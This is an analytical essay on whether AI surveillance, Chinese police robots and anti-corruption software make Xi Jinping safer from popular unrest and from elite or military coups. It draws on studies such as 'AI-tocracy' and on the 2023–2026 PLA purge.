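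AI could strengthen or weaken a Chinese leader's position. Better information would narrow the gap between what Xi knows about a threat and what his generals know, making the dilemma easier to manage. But surveillance that made a popular uprising less likely would also remove one of the generals' reasons to stand by him. An officer has less to fear from staging a coup if he expects cameras and robots to keep order for whoever is in charge than if he expects crowds in the streets.

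McMahon and Slantchev also suggest that the size and complexity of the Soviet, North Korean and Chinese armies could explain why they have stayed out of politics. In a very large and complex army, plotters have to win over or neutralise so many units that a coup may become nearly impossible to organise. They offer this only as an intriguing possibility, and their model does not include it. If they are right, a leader who replaced a mass of soldiers with machines and a small staff would give up a protection that his predecessors had without trying.

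An army can also bring down a ruler without staging a coup, by refusing to defend him against an uprising, as Romanian soldiers did in 1989. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because of this risk. Such armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little motive to save the old ruler.

Automation would more clearly help the leader against the risk that guards stand aside while a crowd storms the leader's compound. Human guards might do so to protect their careers under the next government, a motive that doesn't apply to robots. But the robots' operators could have the same motive, and a handful of them could keep a large force at its base by failing to send it out.

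### What Chinese police have in use

Weber's October 2025 article describes a party that wants a surveillance state with very little human participation. He predicts that robots will move from supporting police officers to arresting dissidents themselves. Much of the article is about where the technology is heading, so readers could easily overestimate how far China has progressed.

Bin Xiaoxin, the Hangzhou police robot in Weber's account, is a real humanoid machine that the public security bureau in the city's Binjiang district introduced in March 2025. It is part of a network of aerial drones, two- and four-legged robots and driverless cars. The machines can recognise faces and make three-dimensional records of crime scenes. When Weber wrote, police allowed robots to guide people and pick out suspicious behaviour, but not to arrest anyone or calm angry people. He reports that Chinese police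 follow the maxim "digital assistants, not digital deciders", and that officers say they need humans for their emotional intelligence and for complex crises. Weber doubts this division of labour will last, partly because police already use robots for dangerous jobs such as defusing bombs.

Newer reports show more robots doing similarly limited work. In December 2025, the Hangzhou government's *Hangzhou debuts first AI traffic officer* described a robot that had been tested at several intersections since October and worked beside a human officer. The robot did not yet have the planned ability to converse using a large language model, and the city was only exploring the idea of a full robot police fleet.

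By 1 May 2026 Hangzhou had a squad of 15 traffic robots on duty. Hangzhou government's *Meet China's first robot traffic police squad* (2026) says the developers studied 28 intersections and collected more than 1,200 hours of traffic data before settling on a design. The robots take over routine work so that human officers can concentrate on accidents and emergencies. Dao Insights' *Robocops* reports that the robots can spot electric bike riders without helmets, vehicles stopped beyond the line and pedestrians standing in traffic lanes, but cannot punish anybody.

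Other cities have used robots in much the same way. In Chengdu, Xinhua's *Robocops hit Chinese city streets* (2025) reported five robots patrolling the busiest square in pairs, alongside human police. They rotated every two to three hours and sent video and alerts to command centres, which could then assist nearby officers. In July 2026, the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots direct traffic in Shanghai* (2026) described two robots working as auxiliary police officers at a crossroads near an exhibition centre. Shenzhen Daily's *Humanoid robot now running traffic duty in Longgang* described a robot that blows a whistle and makes corrective gestures when it detects a violation. The Shenzhen authorities plan to have robots help with drunk-driving checks, accident scenes and collecting evidence, which would bring the machines closer to enforcement.

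The Hangzhou squad, the Chengdu patrol and the Shanghai pair add up to 22 robots. Most of these accounts come from city governments and state media, which have reason to make the machines sound impressive, so their modest claims are fairly believable. Police may be keeping more sensitive equipment secret, but a robot that arrested people in public would be difficult to hide.

None of this makes Xi much less dependent on people. Robots that direct traffic free human officers for emergencies, when a refusal to obey would hurt him most. The machines are also part of local policing. Hangzhou's traffic police developed theirs with local technology companies, and the Chengdu robots send alerts to command centres that support officers on the spot. The reports describe no robot that takes orders from Xi personally, as a machine loyal to him alone would have to.

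Less is publicly known about the army. Anthropic's paper says that the PLA is buying commercial Chinese AI for military use, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A swarm that needs one operator instead of dozens would matter a great deal to the guardianship dilemma. But the paper presents these purchases as preparation for war with other countries and does not say how many people still control the vehicles.

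### Software that acts on its own

AI may replace officials before it replaces police officers, because office work doesn't require robots. In March 2025 the Chinese computer company Lenovo introduced a city-management system built from AI agents (programs that can take actions as well as recommend them). A "superagent" coordinates other agents that handle areas such as transport, commerce and public security. Weber reports that Lenovo chose Yichang and Wuyishan as the first two cities for the system. People in those cities still set the goals and approve crucial decisions, though he thinks the system may soon be able to run without them.

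Weber's information about the system comes from a *China Daily* report and an article on the Chinese site Baidu, both published in the month of the launch. They are good evidence that Lenovo had a product and two cities to try it in, but much weaker evidence of what the agents later did there or how often human officials overruled them.

Weber then imagines what such a system could do after a protest. A police officer tells the superagent to make sure the protest does not happen again. Other agents identify everyone who took part, block them from public transport for two days and restrict where their cars can go. A propaganda agent messages their friends and relatives, marking the protesters as people to avoid. The protesters must do several hours of community service a week and spend an hour a day with a program that mixes interrogation with political instruction. Officials step in only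 when something unusual happens.

Weber's scenario is hypothetical, but it shows how many people the software would bypass. Today the same campaign would involve transport staff, propaganda officials, neighbourhood workers and police interrogators, any of whom could delay it, warn a friend or tell a journalist. In Weber's version, a single officer gives the order, and the rest of the work passes from program to program.

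Weber's scenario also shows the limits of software that cannot act physically. He concedes that such agents mostly act online, where they can cancel a train ticket or keep a connected car from starting. Someone who walks to a protest and leaves his phone at home has much less to fear from them until a person or a robot comes to arrest him.

### Informers and the officers who knock on doors

Minxin Pei, a political scientist at Claremont McKenna College, thinks that outsiders pay too much attention to China's technology. In an interview, *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), he said that the surveillance system depends mainly on people, including up to 15 million informants by his estimate. China's formal security forces are fairly small for the size of the country, but the party can call on neighbourhood committees, party cells in factories and villages, and political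 activists. Local governments also divide neighbourhoods into "grids" of about 1,000 people, each with an attendant who patrols it and reports problems through a smartphone app.

Pei argues that informers are harder to evade than machines. A hat or mask can defeat a facial recognition camera, he says, but people don't know which of their colleagues are reporting on them. He probably understates what the machines can do. In The Living Library's extract from his 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, he describes how police used phone location data to find protesters who had covered their faces.

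He also does not think that technology saves money. Cameras need regular cleaning, maintenance and upgrades. Local governments pay about 85% of China's domestic security budget and are short of funds, so he expects an economic slowdown to hurt the high-tech part of the system first. This makes it less likely that local police will replace people with robots to cut costs, at least while the robots need technicians, charging and a human partner.

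Weber agrees that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door, and that robots do not yet visit dissidents at home, but he says the party is working to change this. It has drones that can follow protesters around a city, and he expects it to want self-driving cars that could lock a dissident inside and take her to a police station. Humanoid robots would eventually do the work that still needs arms and legs. He also notes that the East German secret police collected more data than its analysts could process, and that AI has made such processing easy.

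The robots on Chinese streets in mid-2026 are closer to Pei's description than to Weber's forecast. But Pei gave his interview in March 2024, before Chinese companies were offering cheap models that could run AI agents, so his view of the technology is more dated than his account of the informers. Some of the informers' work also looks easier to automate than the rest. Pei found that only about 3% of the information from the largest group of informants concerned targets such as dissidents and members of the banned Falun Gong movement. The other 97% was about what was going on in society. Software that reads online complaints could plausibly supply part of that, but joining an underground church would be much harder to automate.

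Even if Pei is right, his objection applies more to the party's control of the public than to Xi's safety from the elite. Informers are scattered and mostly unarmed, and they answer to local officials. A plot among them would have almost no chance of removing Xi, so under the loyalty condition he can keep them loyal with small rewards. Replacing the few thousand people who command, transport and supply the troops around Beijing with machines could make Xi safer even if he always relied on millions of informers, but it could also put him in more danger if three or four generals controlled the machines.

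Pei's account of repression suggests that this would matter most when the party relies on reactive repression, which crushes opposition after it has organised, rather than preventive repression, which stops it from organising. In The Diplomat's *The Sentinel State* (2024), he warned that reactive repression may fail to save a dictatorship in a crisis because the security forces, especially the army, may not carry out the ruler's orders. He told Cheung that he expects the party to use more reactive repression as prevention becomes less effective. In such a crisis, Xi would need large numbers of armed people to obey him within hours, and a robot that directs traffic could not replace them.

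## AI surveillance of citizens and what it tells the leader

Surveillance that kept crowds from forming would spare Xi from having to order soldiers to disperse them, an order they might disobey. There is fairly good evidence that police technology reduces local protest in China. It is less clear that this protects Xi himself as well as the party, and the same technology may give him a false idea of what the public thinks.

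### Whether police AI reduces unrest

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, collected records of 9,267 protests, public demands and political threats in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database compiled by software from news reports worldwide. They also searched nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 by police and other public security bodies. One police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

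Police bought more of this technology after unrest. When a prefecture, the level of government below a province, had one standard deviation more unrest, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter. A standard deviation measures how widely figures spread around their average. Purchases were only slightly higher just before the unrest, so the police were mostly reacting to it. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

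Showing that the purchases worked is harder. Police buy the most AI where they expect unrest, so a city with a lot of it might have more protests than a neighbouring city even if the AI prevents some. Beraja and colleagues addressed this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but is outside police control. They started with 18 weather measures and used a statistical procedure to pick the combinations that best predicted local unrest, taking into account whether people were protesting elsewhere in China that day. They then tested whether weather that usually goes with unrest led to less of it where the police already had more AI.

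Police AI weakened the link between protest-friendly weather and unrest. In a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, a shift of one standard deviation towards protest-friendly weather was associated with about 0.92 standard deviations more unrest. In a prefecture with one standard deviation more AI, the same shift was associated with about 0.69 standard deviations more unrest, a quarter less. The effect of the weather fell by at least half where police had bought many cameras as well as the software to search them, but cameras without the software made no measurable difference.

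AI bought by public hospitals, schools and banks did not have the same effect, which counts against the explanation that well-run cities simply buy more technology and also have fewer protests. But the amount of AI in a city is not random, unlike the weather, and in its simplest form the main result only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. GDELT also contains only events that reached the news, and a city that can stop a protest may be able to stop the reporting of it. Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so censorship is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

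The main estimates exclude contracts signed by the central and provincial governments. They cover city police dealing with local disputes, few of which could have endangered Xi. Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability does not yet depend mainly on AI. But they find that protest indirectly leads to better tools for use against it, because companies that won police contracts in places with recent unrest released about 49% more software within two years and became three times as likely to start exporting.

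### Arrests in place of welfare

*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) predicts that surveillance will lead to more arrests and less generous public spending. A ruler who can't tell his determined opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied has to buy off the public at large, for example with welfare, so that the dissatisfied don't join a protest. If he can identify the determined opponents, it is cheaper to arrest them.

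Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a national police programme that the Ministry of Public Security proposed in 1998. Its first phase linked population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a train to Beijing, the system alerted his local police, who sent officers to stop him. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Xu compared how security spending changed in the two groups, which removes any fixed difference between them. Spending rose by 11.6% more in the early group's counties than in the others, or by 3.6% more using a more conservative method.

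In the second phase, between 2008 and 2012, the government put surveillance cameras on the streets of some 660 pilot counties and districts. Using a US congressional commission's list of political prisoners, Xu found that each pilot county detained about 0.1 more activists a year than it otherwise would have. The average county detained only 0.13 a year, so the cameras nearly doubled the number.

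Welfare and farm spending grew more slowly in the counties that completed the first phase early. The total shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra money for security, so security spending can explain only part of it. Spending less on welfare and farming saves money but makes the party more dependent on finding its opponents before they start a protest, because people who receive less from the state have less reason to stay out of one.

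By 2017, the pilot counties were detaining no more activists than other counties. Xu suggests that police had already arrested most of the dissidents they could find, or that dissidents had learned to hide. He cannot distinguish between these explanations with his data, though they have opposite implications for the party.

### Newer systems and newer studies

Xu's data end in 2017 and those of Beraja and colleagues in 2020, before Chinese police had large language models. Weber reports that these models can let police search hundreds of thousands of cameras for targets such as a person in a green hoodie or a car that has behaved oddly over the past week. Police with such tools could plausibly be more effective than the older estimates imply, but most newer research addresses other questions.

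Xu's later work, summarised in Rutgers' *China Calendar* (2022), found that digital surveillance discourages political participation. He used experiments, a national survey and a study of the aftermath of the 2015 Tianjin explosion. He argues that such surveillance can spread quickly without much resistance because it intrudes so little on people's lives. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that monitoring also makes people more obedient in everyday matters, but that the effect weakens as they get used to it and reconsider how likely they are to be punished. If that is right, a study of the first years after installation would overstate the lasting benefit to the party.

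In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems in six countries, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a predictive policing system. They found that weak human oversight and pooling administrative data for police use help governments repress people. They did not measure whether any of the systems reduced unrest.

### The crowds of 2022 and 2024

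The surveillance network has failed to prevent public protests at least twice since those data end. On 13 October 2022, banners appeared on Beijing's Sitong Bridge calling for elections, an end to covid lockdowns and the removal of the "dictator" Xi Jinping. Six weeks later, ten people died in a high-rise fire in Ürümqi, and many Chinese blamed the lockdown for their deaths. Weber reports that thousands of people then protested in several cities, many holding up blank sheets of paper. The largest protests were in Shanghai, more than 3,000 kilometres from the fire. Observers generally regard the nationwide protests as the biggest demonstrations against the government since 1989.

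Two years later, tens of thousands of students in Henan province took up cycling at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, about 65 kilometres away. Officials watched the rides grow for weeks until the bicycles blocked the highway in early November 2024, then abruptly stopped them. Weber counts this as another failure of surveillance because the cameras and drones had not prepared officials for how popular the rides would become.

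The Kaifeng rides are weaker evidence than the 2022 protests because the students carried Chinese flags and broke no obvious political taboo, so the police had little reason to stop them early. Cameras recorded the cyclists, but officials had no forecast of how many more would come, and perhaps lacked the confidence to act before their superiors did.

In 2022 the police could identify many protesters, but mostly after the protests. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that AI is good at confirming the identity of people the police already suspect, but much worse at picking out future troublemakers among millions of ordinary people. Prevention is harder still when a whole city shares a grievance, because there may be no organisers to arrest beforehand. This fits fairly well with the earlier studies, since arresting known activists only prevents protests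 that depend on them, and the November 2022 protests seem to have needed very few activists.

Those protests may have changed policy, since Beijing lifted most of its covid restrictions on 7 December. But they did not visibly divide the leadership, and Xi kept all his posts. The largest unrest in 33 years was not enough to threaten him without somebody inside the elite ready to exploit it.

### How fear spoils the data

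Surveillance may also mislead the ruler. Suppose that 30% of a city's residents are angry about a policy. After the police detain a few people for complaining online, only 3% still complain, mostly through puns and euphemisms. Censors delete the complaints they recognise. Engineers then train software on the remaining posts, which include few examples of how angry people write, and the software estimates that only 1% of residents are discontented.

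More arrests would further reduce the amount of dissent that surveillance records. The leader would see the same decline whether people had become happier or more frightened, and he could not tell which from the data. If he takes the decline at face value, he will continue the policy that people are angry about, and their anger will grow. When a shock brings them onto the streets, they may protest in ways that the software was not designed to recognize. Few systems would have classified holding a blank sheet of paper as a protest before demonstrators in China did it in November 2022.

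Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University, tested part of this argument in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which people who fear repression behave strategically, so their behaviour gives AI less information to learn from. Yang used an AI experiment and a dataset on Chinese censorship, and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) reproduces his summary of the results. He found that the more past censorship and repression there was, the less accurately AI identified what to censor. Accuracy dropped further in crises, when people revealed what they really thought, and more data did not easily solve the problem.

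This limitation is serious because a ruler most needs the software to work during a crisis. However, Yang measured how well AI censors, which is only indirectly related to how well a leader understands his country. Even if the software missed many forbidden posts, Xi could still learn of public anger from the police, foreign news or a relative.

*Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022) extends the argument to the ruler, arguing that AI can undermine an autocracy by reinforcing its leaders' ideology and fantasies at the expense of an accurate picture of the world. The leaders themselves would find this bias hardest to notice, and could not easily correct it even if they did. The essay offers little direct evidence. In a 2023 post on the blog Crooked Timber, one of the three called its bold arguments "plausibility claims" and praised Yang, who had independently developed a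 similar idea, for testing it against real data.

The mistakes over covid look like the delusion they describe, but there is no public evidence that AI caused the mistakes. Xi had tied himself to the lockdowns politically, and officials had reasons to enforce them regardless of what any software showed. Leaders also misjudged the public long before computers existed. Ceaușescu himself called the Bucharest rally of December 1989, apparently expecting the crowd to cheer.

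A government can fill some of the gaps in its software's training data with text from freer countries. Yang found that the existence of the free world helps AI to censor, and the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that posts on X or Facebook could supply the political language missing from Chinese platforms. It expects this to help only partly, and Chinese users keep inventing new puns and cultural references to avoid detection. Yang's paper was in circulation by 2023, and language models trained on text from around the world may already have much of this advantage, so its results may understate what a Chinese censor can do today.

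### Why rare threats are hard to find

A second difficulty, which better training data would not remove, is that real threats are rare, so even accurate software can flag mostly harmless people. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of software that scans a million people, of whom ten are real threats, and is right 99% of the time. It would probably find all ten, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of everyone else, which is almost 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand would be a threat.

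Police can make the software less sensitive, but then it misses some of the ten people it should catch. If they investigate everyone it flags, they waste time on thousands of harmless people and make them angry. Anastasopoulos and Lian think the party swings between the two errors, tightening control until people object and then suddenly loosening it, as it did in 2022. They conclude that no amount of computing power will end the problem.

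The problem of false alarms is overstated. If the software wrongly flagged only one harmless person in 100,000, the same scan of a million people would produce about ten real threats and ten mistakes, which any police force could handle. Police can also check a long list against travel records or ask an informer, and a party willing to detain innocent people can tolerate more errors than a democracy could. The stronger part of the argument is that people change their behaviour once they know what the software is looking for. Engineers also can't easily measure how often the software misses threats, because nobody knows about the missed ones.

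Xi's most dangerous opponents are also the rarest. A conspiracy among senior officers might involve ten people in a country of 1.4 billion, and they are unlikely to post about it. A system that predicts street protests from crowd behaviour would have almost no data for detecting such a plot. Finding plotters requires closely monitoring a small number of officials and officers, which is a different task with different tools.

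### What sensors can tell Beijing

Weber argues that live camera data can address the information problem by bypassing the local officials who play down riots. Hebei province already shares a data system with Beijing, and Shanghai and two neighbouring provinces have begun to pool their data. These two regions contain about 283 million people, a fifth of China's population. Information from Tibet still passes through layers of officials, though Weber expects the party to set up a national command centre soon.

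AI surveillance is a good way for Xi to catch officials lying about events. A camera can show him that a factory has closed, that shops are empty or that 500 people are standing outside a bank. But citizens also hide their opinions, and footage of people walking quietly down a street does not reveal whether they support him. He would still have to learn what the public thinks from what people say, and frightened people choose their words carefully.

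Officials can also distort digital systems. In 2022, depositors in Henan who faced losing their savings in a banking scandal planned to protest. Local officials reportedly turned their covid health codes red, which falsely marked them as health risks and barred them from travelling. Anastasopoulos and Lian add that local officials may suppress alerts when Beijing demands stability and inflate them when it demands vigilance, while companies exaggerate how reliable their products are. Leaders may trust the resulting data more than a written report because it looks objective.

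Direct information can also hurt Xi politically. Chinese security agencies have long tolerated complaints about local officials because these direct anger away from the centre. Weber points out that if citizens know Beijing can see everything, they may ask why it does nothing about their grievances. Xi could then no longer blame a county official for hiding the truth from him.

### Whether quiet streets protect Xi or only the party

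Public unrest helped bring down Hu Yaobang and Zhao Ziyang by giving more powerful colleagues a reason to act. A supreme leader could face a similar danger if his colleagues blamed him for a crisis and disagreed about using force. Surveillance that prevented protests would remove this reason for them to split.

Xu also suggests that a ruler who stops protests early needs the army and the paramilitary police less often to suppress them, which should lower the risk that these forces seize power. He did not test this and proposes it for future research. The idea is reasonable, since each time a ruler calls in the army he shows the generals how much he needs them.

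Prevention can still fail, and the ruler then depends on armed people as much as before. Iran had installed AI cameras to enforce its dress code for women, yet in January 2026 millions joined protests in all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the government survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000 people.

Surveillance that prevents protests would also help someone who had just overthrown Xi. A new ruler is most vulnerable in the first days, when nobody knows whether others will accept him. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained Mikhail Gorbachev and declared a state of emergency, but tens of thousands of people gathered around the Russian parliament, the troops did not storm it, and the coup collapsed within three days. The plotters might have had a better chance if they had controlled a network able to track the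 first few hundred people on their way to the building, and a potential plotter in Beijing can foresee that advantage.

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects could offset each other. Suppose major unrest has a 10% chance of occurring each year. Insiders have a 10% chance of removing Xi in a year with unrest and a 1% chance in a quiet year. His overall risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.9% a year. If surveillance halves the chance of unrest, his risk falls to about 1.5%. But if potential plotters become bolder because they no longer fear mass unrest, the risk in quiet years might rise from 1% to 1.5%. That would bring his overall risk back to about 1.9%, even though the party would face major unrest half as often.

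## AI surveillance of officials and officers, and the military purge of 2023–2026

To protect himself from the elite, Xi has to watch a few hundred people, some of whom command the agencies that would do the watching. AI could help him do this. The purge that removed most of China's top commanders between 2023 and 2026 is the best available test of whether it already has, but no public information about the purge shows that it has.

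### Watching a few hundred powerful people

The elite is small enough for human investigators to watch. In CSIS's *Assessing Xi’s Unprecedented Purges of China’s Military* (2026), a collection of essays from an American think tank, the political scientist Taylor Fravel counts roughly 176 senior posts in the PLA. Xi could assign 20 investigators to each post with only about 3,520 people. No government could watch 1.4 billion people that closely without machines, so software saves far more labour in monitoring the public than in monitoring generals.

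A bigger difficulty is that members of the elite may control the tools that should expose them. A provincial party secretary, unlike an ordinary citizen, can put pressure on the people who run a police database. In 2011, security officials in Chongqing, a city run by the ambitious Politburo member Bo Xilai, reportedly tapped a phone call to Hu Jintao, then China's leader.

The army has the same problem. Admiral Miao Hua ran the CMC's Political Work Department, which handles officers' appointments, from 2017 until late 2024. The party later expelled him. If the army had used software to grade officers' loyalty in those years, the results would probably have gone to his department.

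The behaviour of powerful people is also harder to interpret. A shopkeeper who visited three generals in a week would stand out, but such visits would be ordinary work for another general.

### From a bank record to a dismissal

Using software to remove an official takes four steps, and each can fail. Agencies collect data about him, the software flags something unusual, people investigate, and a superior decides to dismiss him.

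Banks, land registries, airlines and phone companies hold records of officials' assets, travel and contacts. But officials can hide some of this by putting a flat in a cousin's name, taking bribes in cash, or leaving their phones at home when they meet a friend. An agency that wants to protect an official can also delay handing over its records.

The software then checks for mismatches, such as a villa no civil servant could afford. This could work well against corruption but still give Xi very little information about loyalty. Thomas Christensen, a political scientist at Columbia University, writes in the CSIS collection that the entire PLA has long been corrupt, and that everyone near the top has paid, taken or tolerated bribes.

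Suppose that 160 of the 176 senior officers are corrupt, that five are plotting against Xi, and that the plotters are no more likely to be corrupt than their colleagues. Software that judges corruption correctly 90% of the time would flag about 146 officers, around four of them plotters. Plotters would make up 2.8% of the flagged officers, the same as their share of all 176. The flags would not help Xi identify the plotters, but they would give him grounds to dismiss almost anyone he chose.

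When an AI system flags someone, people still have to build the case. An investigator may owe his career to the suspect or fear him. He may also invent a case to please his superiors, and a warning from the system would make the false accusation look more credible.

The last step is political. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think* that a plenum, a full meeting of the Central Committee, has to review any case against one of the committee's members, but suspects usually disappear long before it meets. Someone still has to arrest them, and a general with bodyguards is harder to arrest than a low-level local official.

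An example with invented numbers shows how these weaknesses combine. Useful data exist on half of disloyal officials. The software flags 60% of those, investigators build a case against half of the people flagged, and the leader acts on 80% of the cases. The process catches 12% of disloyal officials. Perfect software would raise this only to 20%, because missing data, timid investigators and the leader's reluctance to act would remain.

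### Zero Trust

China has already tried software like this on civilian officials. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the party's discipline bodies developed a system called Zero Trust, which could cross-check more than 150 government databases. It looked for signs of corruption such as property transfers, land purchases and sudden jumps in savings. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019) reported that the system operated in only 30 counties and cities and had helped catch 8,721 officials.

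In Futurism's *Did it work too well?*, an unnamed researcher who worked on Zero Trust says that the system was right in most cases but poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions. Humans therefore had to work closely with it, and they always made the final decision about a person's fate.

Chen wrote that officials were resisting the system, and suggested that corrupt officials would want to get rid of it because it could catch them. The system's poor explanations may also have put people off, since an investigator needs more than an alert from a computer to accuse a colleague. If Chen is right about the motive, the people whom Zero Trust monitored had enough influence to obstruct it, even though most of them were presumably minor local officials with much less influence than generals.

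The system's results were also small compared with the party's ordinary discipline work. According to Antena 3's *Xi Jinping a exclus din partid un număr record de lideri* (2026), a Romanian report based on BBC coverage, the party disciplined 680,000 people in the first nine months of 2026. At that pace, it disciplines 8,721 people every three and a half days.

### What discipline bodies used in 2025 and 2026

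Newer tools can read documents and trace connections that Zero Trust might have missed. *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, a commentary from the Singaporean research institute RSIS, describes how the discipline commission in Suihua, a city in Heilongjiang, used a DeepSeek language model to examine old-age subsidies in March 2025. Investigators found that three dead people were still receiving payments, then uncovered collusion behind the claims.

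An ordinary database search could have matched payments against death records. In RSIS's other, more impressive example, DeepSeek took 72 hours to identify a bribery network that ran through 20 shell companies, a job that would have taken about three months by hand. Investigators would need this ability to follow a general's money. However, the claim is hard to check because RSIS does not name the people or the agency involved.

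In Zhejiang province, a system issues warnings when officials use their authority in ways that depart from established norms. *The Sword That Cuts Inward*, a blog post by Xiong that is sympathetic to the party, presents this as AI that restrains the powerful instead of controlling citizens. But whoever sets the norms decides which conduct the system restrains. A leader who set them could have the software flag disobedience to him and ignore his own conduct.

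The government also wants to use AI to detect corruption in public contracts. According to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*, the state planning agency and seven other agencies issued guidelines for software that flags irregular tenders, checks the decisions of review committees and searches for signs of bid-rigging. The guidelines set out what agencies should use but don't show that the software works.

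The Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the party's main anti-corruption body, has been vague about its own tools. In October 2026 it promised to "leverage technology" to work more effectively, according to Freedom Bunker's *Turning The Knife Inward* (2026), a repost of political commentary that gives no details of the technology. The Central Committee's communiqué from the same week, which appears in HK01's *五中全會：增選中央軍委副主席張升民為中央政治局委員* (2026), has a passage on improving the supervision of officials. The passage calls for closer cooperation between supervisory bodies and more use of inspection teams, but doesn't mention AI or data.

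A deputy secretary of the discipline commission said that the authorities had punished almost 8 million people since November 2012, including 963 senior officials, according to Freedom Bunker. Senior officials are about one in 8,000 of those punished. Software could save the commission a lot of work on ordinary cases while making little difference to Xi's control of the elite.

### How the purge reached the top

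Xi had purged generals before 2023. *Why Is Xi Still Purging His Generals?* (Wuthnow 2026) cites an official list of 31 current or former generals punished as of March 2015. One was Xu Caihou, a former CMC vice-chairman, but most were lower-ranking and held obscure regional posts.

The second wave began in July 2023 with the leaders of the Rocket Force, which controls China's nuclear missiles. Xi eventually purged all four of its past commanders. Li Shangfu lost his post as defence minister later in 2023, and the party expelled him and his predecessor, Wei Fenghe, in June 2024 for soliciting huge sums of money. Li had run the department that buys the army's equipment.

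That same month, Xi gathered senior officers at Yan'an, the party's wartime base, and told discipline inspectors to widen and deepen their work. Wuthnow studied a Pentagon list of 43 officers purged between 2023 and December 2025. Of the 15 purged before the Yan'an meeting, 13 had links to the Rocket Force or the equipment department, while 21 of the 25 purged afterwards came from other parts of the armed forces. The dates for the remaining three are unclear.

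Miao Hua disappeared from public view in November 2024, and He Weidong, a CMC vice-chairman and Politburo member, followed in March 2025. On 17 October 2025 the defence ministry announced that the party had expelled both men and seven other officers, accusing them of crimes involving extremely large sums of money. Infobae's *Quiénes son los generales y funcionarios expulsados del Partido Comunista Chino* (2025) lists the nine, who included the commander of the People's Armed Police and the executive deputy director of the army's joint operations centre, which Xi heads. The Central Committee confirmed the expulsions at its fourth plenum the following week.

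On 24 January 2026 the ministry announced investigations into Zhang Youxia, the army's most senior general, and Liu Zhenli, chief of the Joint Staff Department. Zhang's family had long been close to Xi's, and both generals had combat experience, which is now rare in the PLA. The army's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, accused them of undermining Xi's authority as CMC chairman. Eighteen days later Xi told the armed forces that the past year had been "unusual and extraordinary", as reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese President Xi Jinping makes rare public reference to recent military purges* (2026). He praised ordinary soldiers for their loyalty.

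Zhang and Liu lost their seats on the state CMC in August. In September the party expelled them, accusing them of disloyalty and of "forming cliques", according to Freedom Bunker.

By February 2026, Lin and colleagues had counted 36 generals and lieutenant generals whom the authorities had officially purged since 2022, and another 65 who were missing or potentially purged. These two groups included 41 of the 47 officers who were full generals in 2022 or became one later. The totals that include missing officers are uncertain because Lin and colleagues inferred many of those cases from absences at meetings the officers should have attended, and some absent officers may not have been purged. Wang Qiang, who commanded the region that includes Beijing, went missing and later reappeared, though Xi then replaced him.

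The Central Committee held its fifth plenum from 26 to 29 October 2026. *China's Communist Party conclave on toughening discipline sees record expulsions, absences* (Reuters, 2026) puts attendance at 279, down from 364 in July 2024 and 315 in October 2025. The committee had 376 full and alternate members when it was named in 2022. The plenum ratified the expulsion of 33 officials, including 16 from the military. They included Zhang Youxia and Ma Xingrui, a civilian who had run Xinjiang. This is the first party term since 1980 in which three sitting Politburo members (He Weidong, Ma and Zhang) have lost their places.

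The 33 expulsions were a record for one plenum, but Rediff's *Xi continues culling party leaders* (2026) notes that most of the cases were already known. The plenum formally completed a purge that had gone on for months. Antena 3 counts 51 members removed in Xi's third term, compared with 35 in his first and five in his second.

Xi had begun to refill the army's senior posts by then. In February 2026, permanent appointees held only 11 of the 52 key positions that Lin and colleagues examined, while acting officers held another 23. CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026) reported in August that new full generals had taken over important commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers still seemed to hold many other posts.

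### The rise of Zhang Shengmin

The CMC had seven members in 2022 and now has two, Xi and General Zhang Shengmin. Zhang leads the CMC's discipline commission, which investigated his former colleagues. He became a CMC vice-chairman in October 2025 and joined the Politburo a year later. According to Reuters, the party had not added anyone to the Politburo at a mid-term plenum since 1994. Zhang is the only soldier on the Politburo, according to LB.ua's *У Китаї понад чверть членів Центрального комітету не зявилися на пленум* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on the *Guardian*'s coverage.

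Zhang Shengmin is probably a less dangerous deputy than Zhang Youxia was. He made his career in political and disciplinary work, so combat units have less reason to follow him, and many officers must resent him for investigating their friends. In terms of the guardianship dilemma, his chance of leading a successful coup is low, so Xi can keep him loyal with a fairly small reward. But his investigators have gathered evidence on much of the officer corps, and they can influence what evidence Xi sees.

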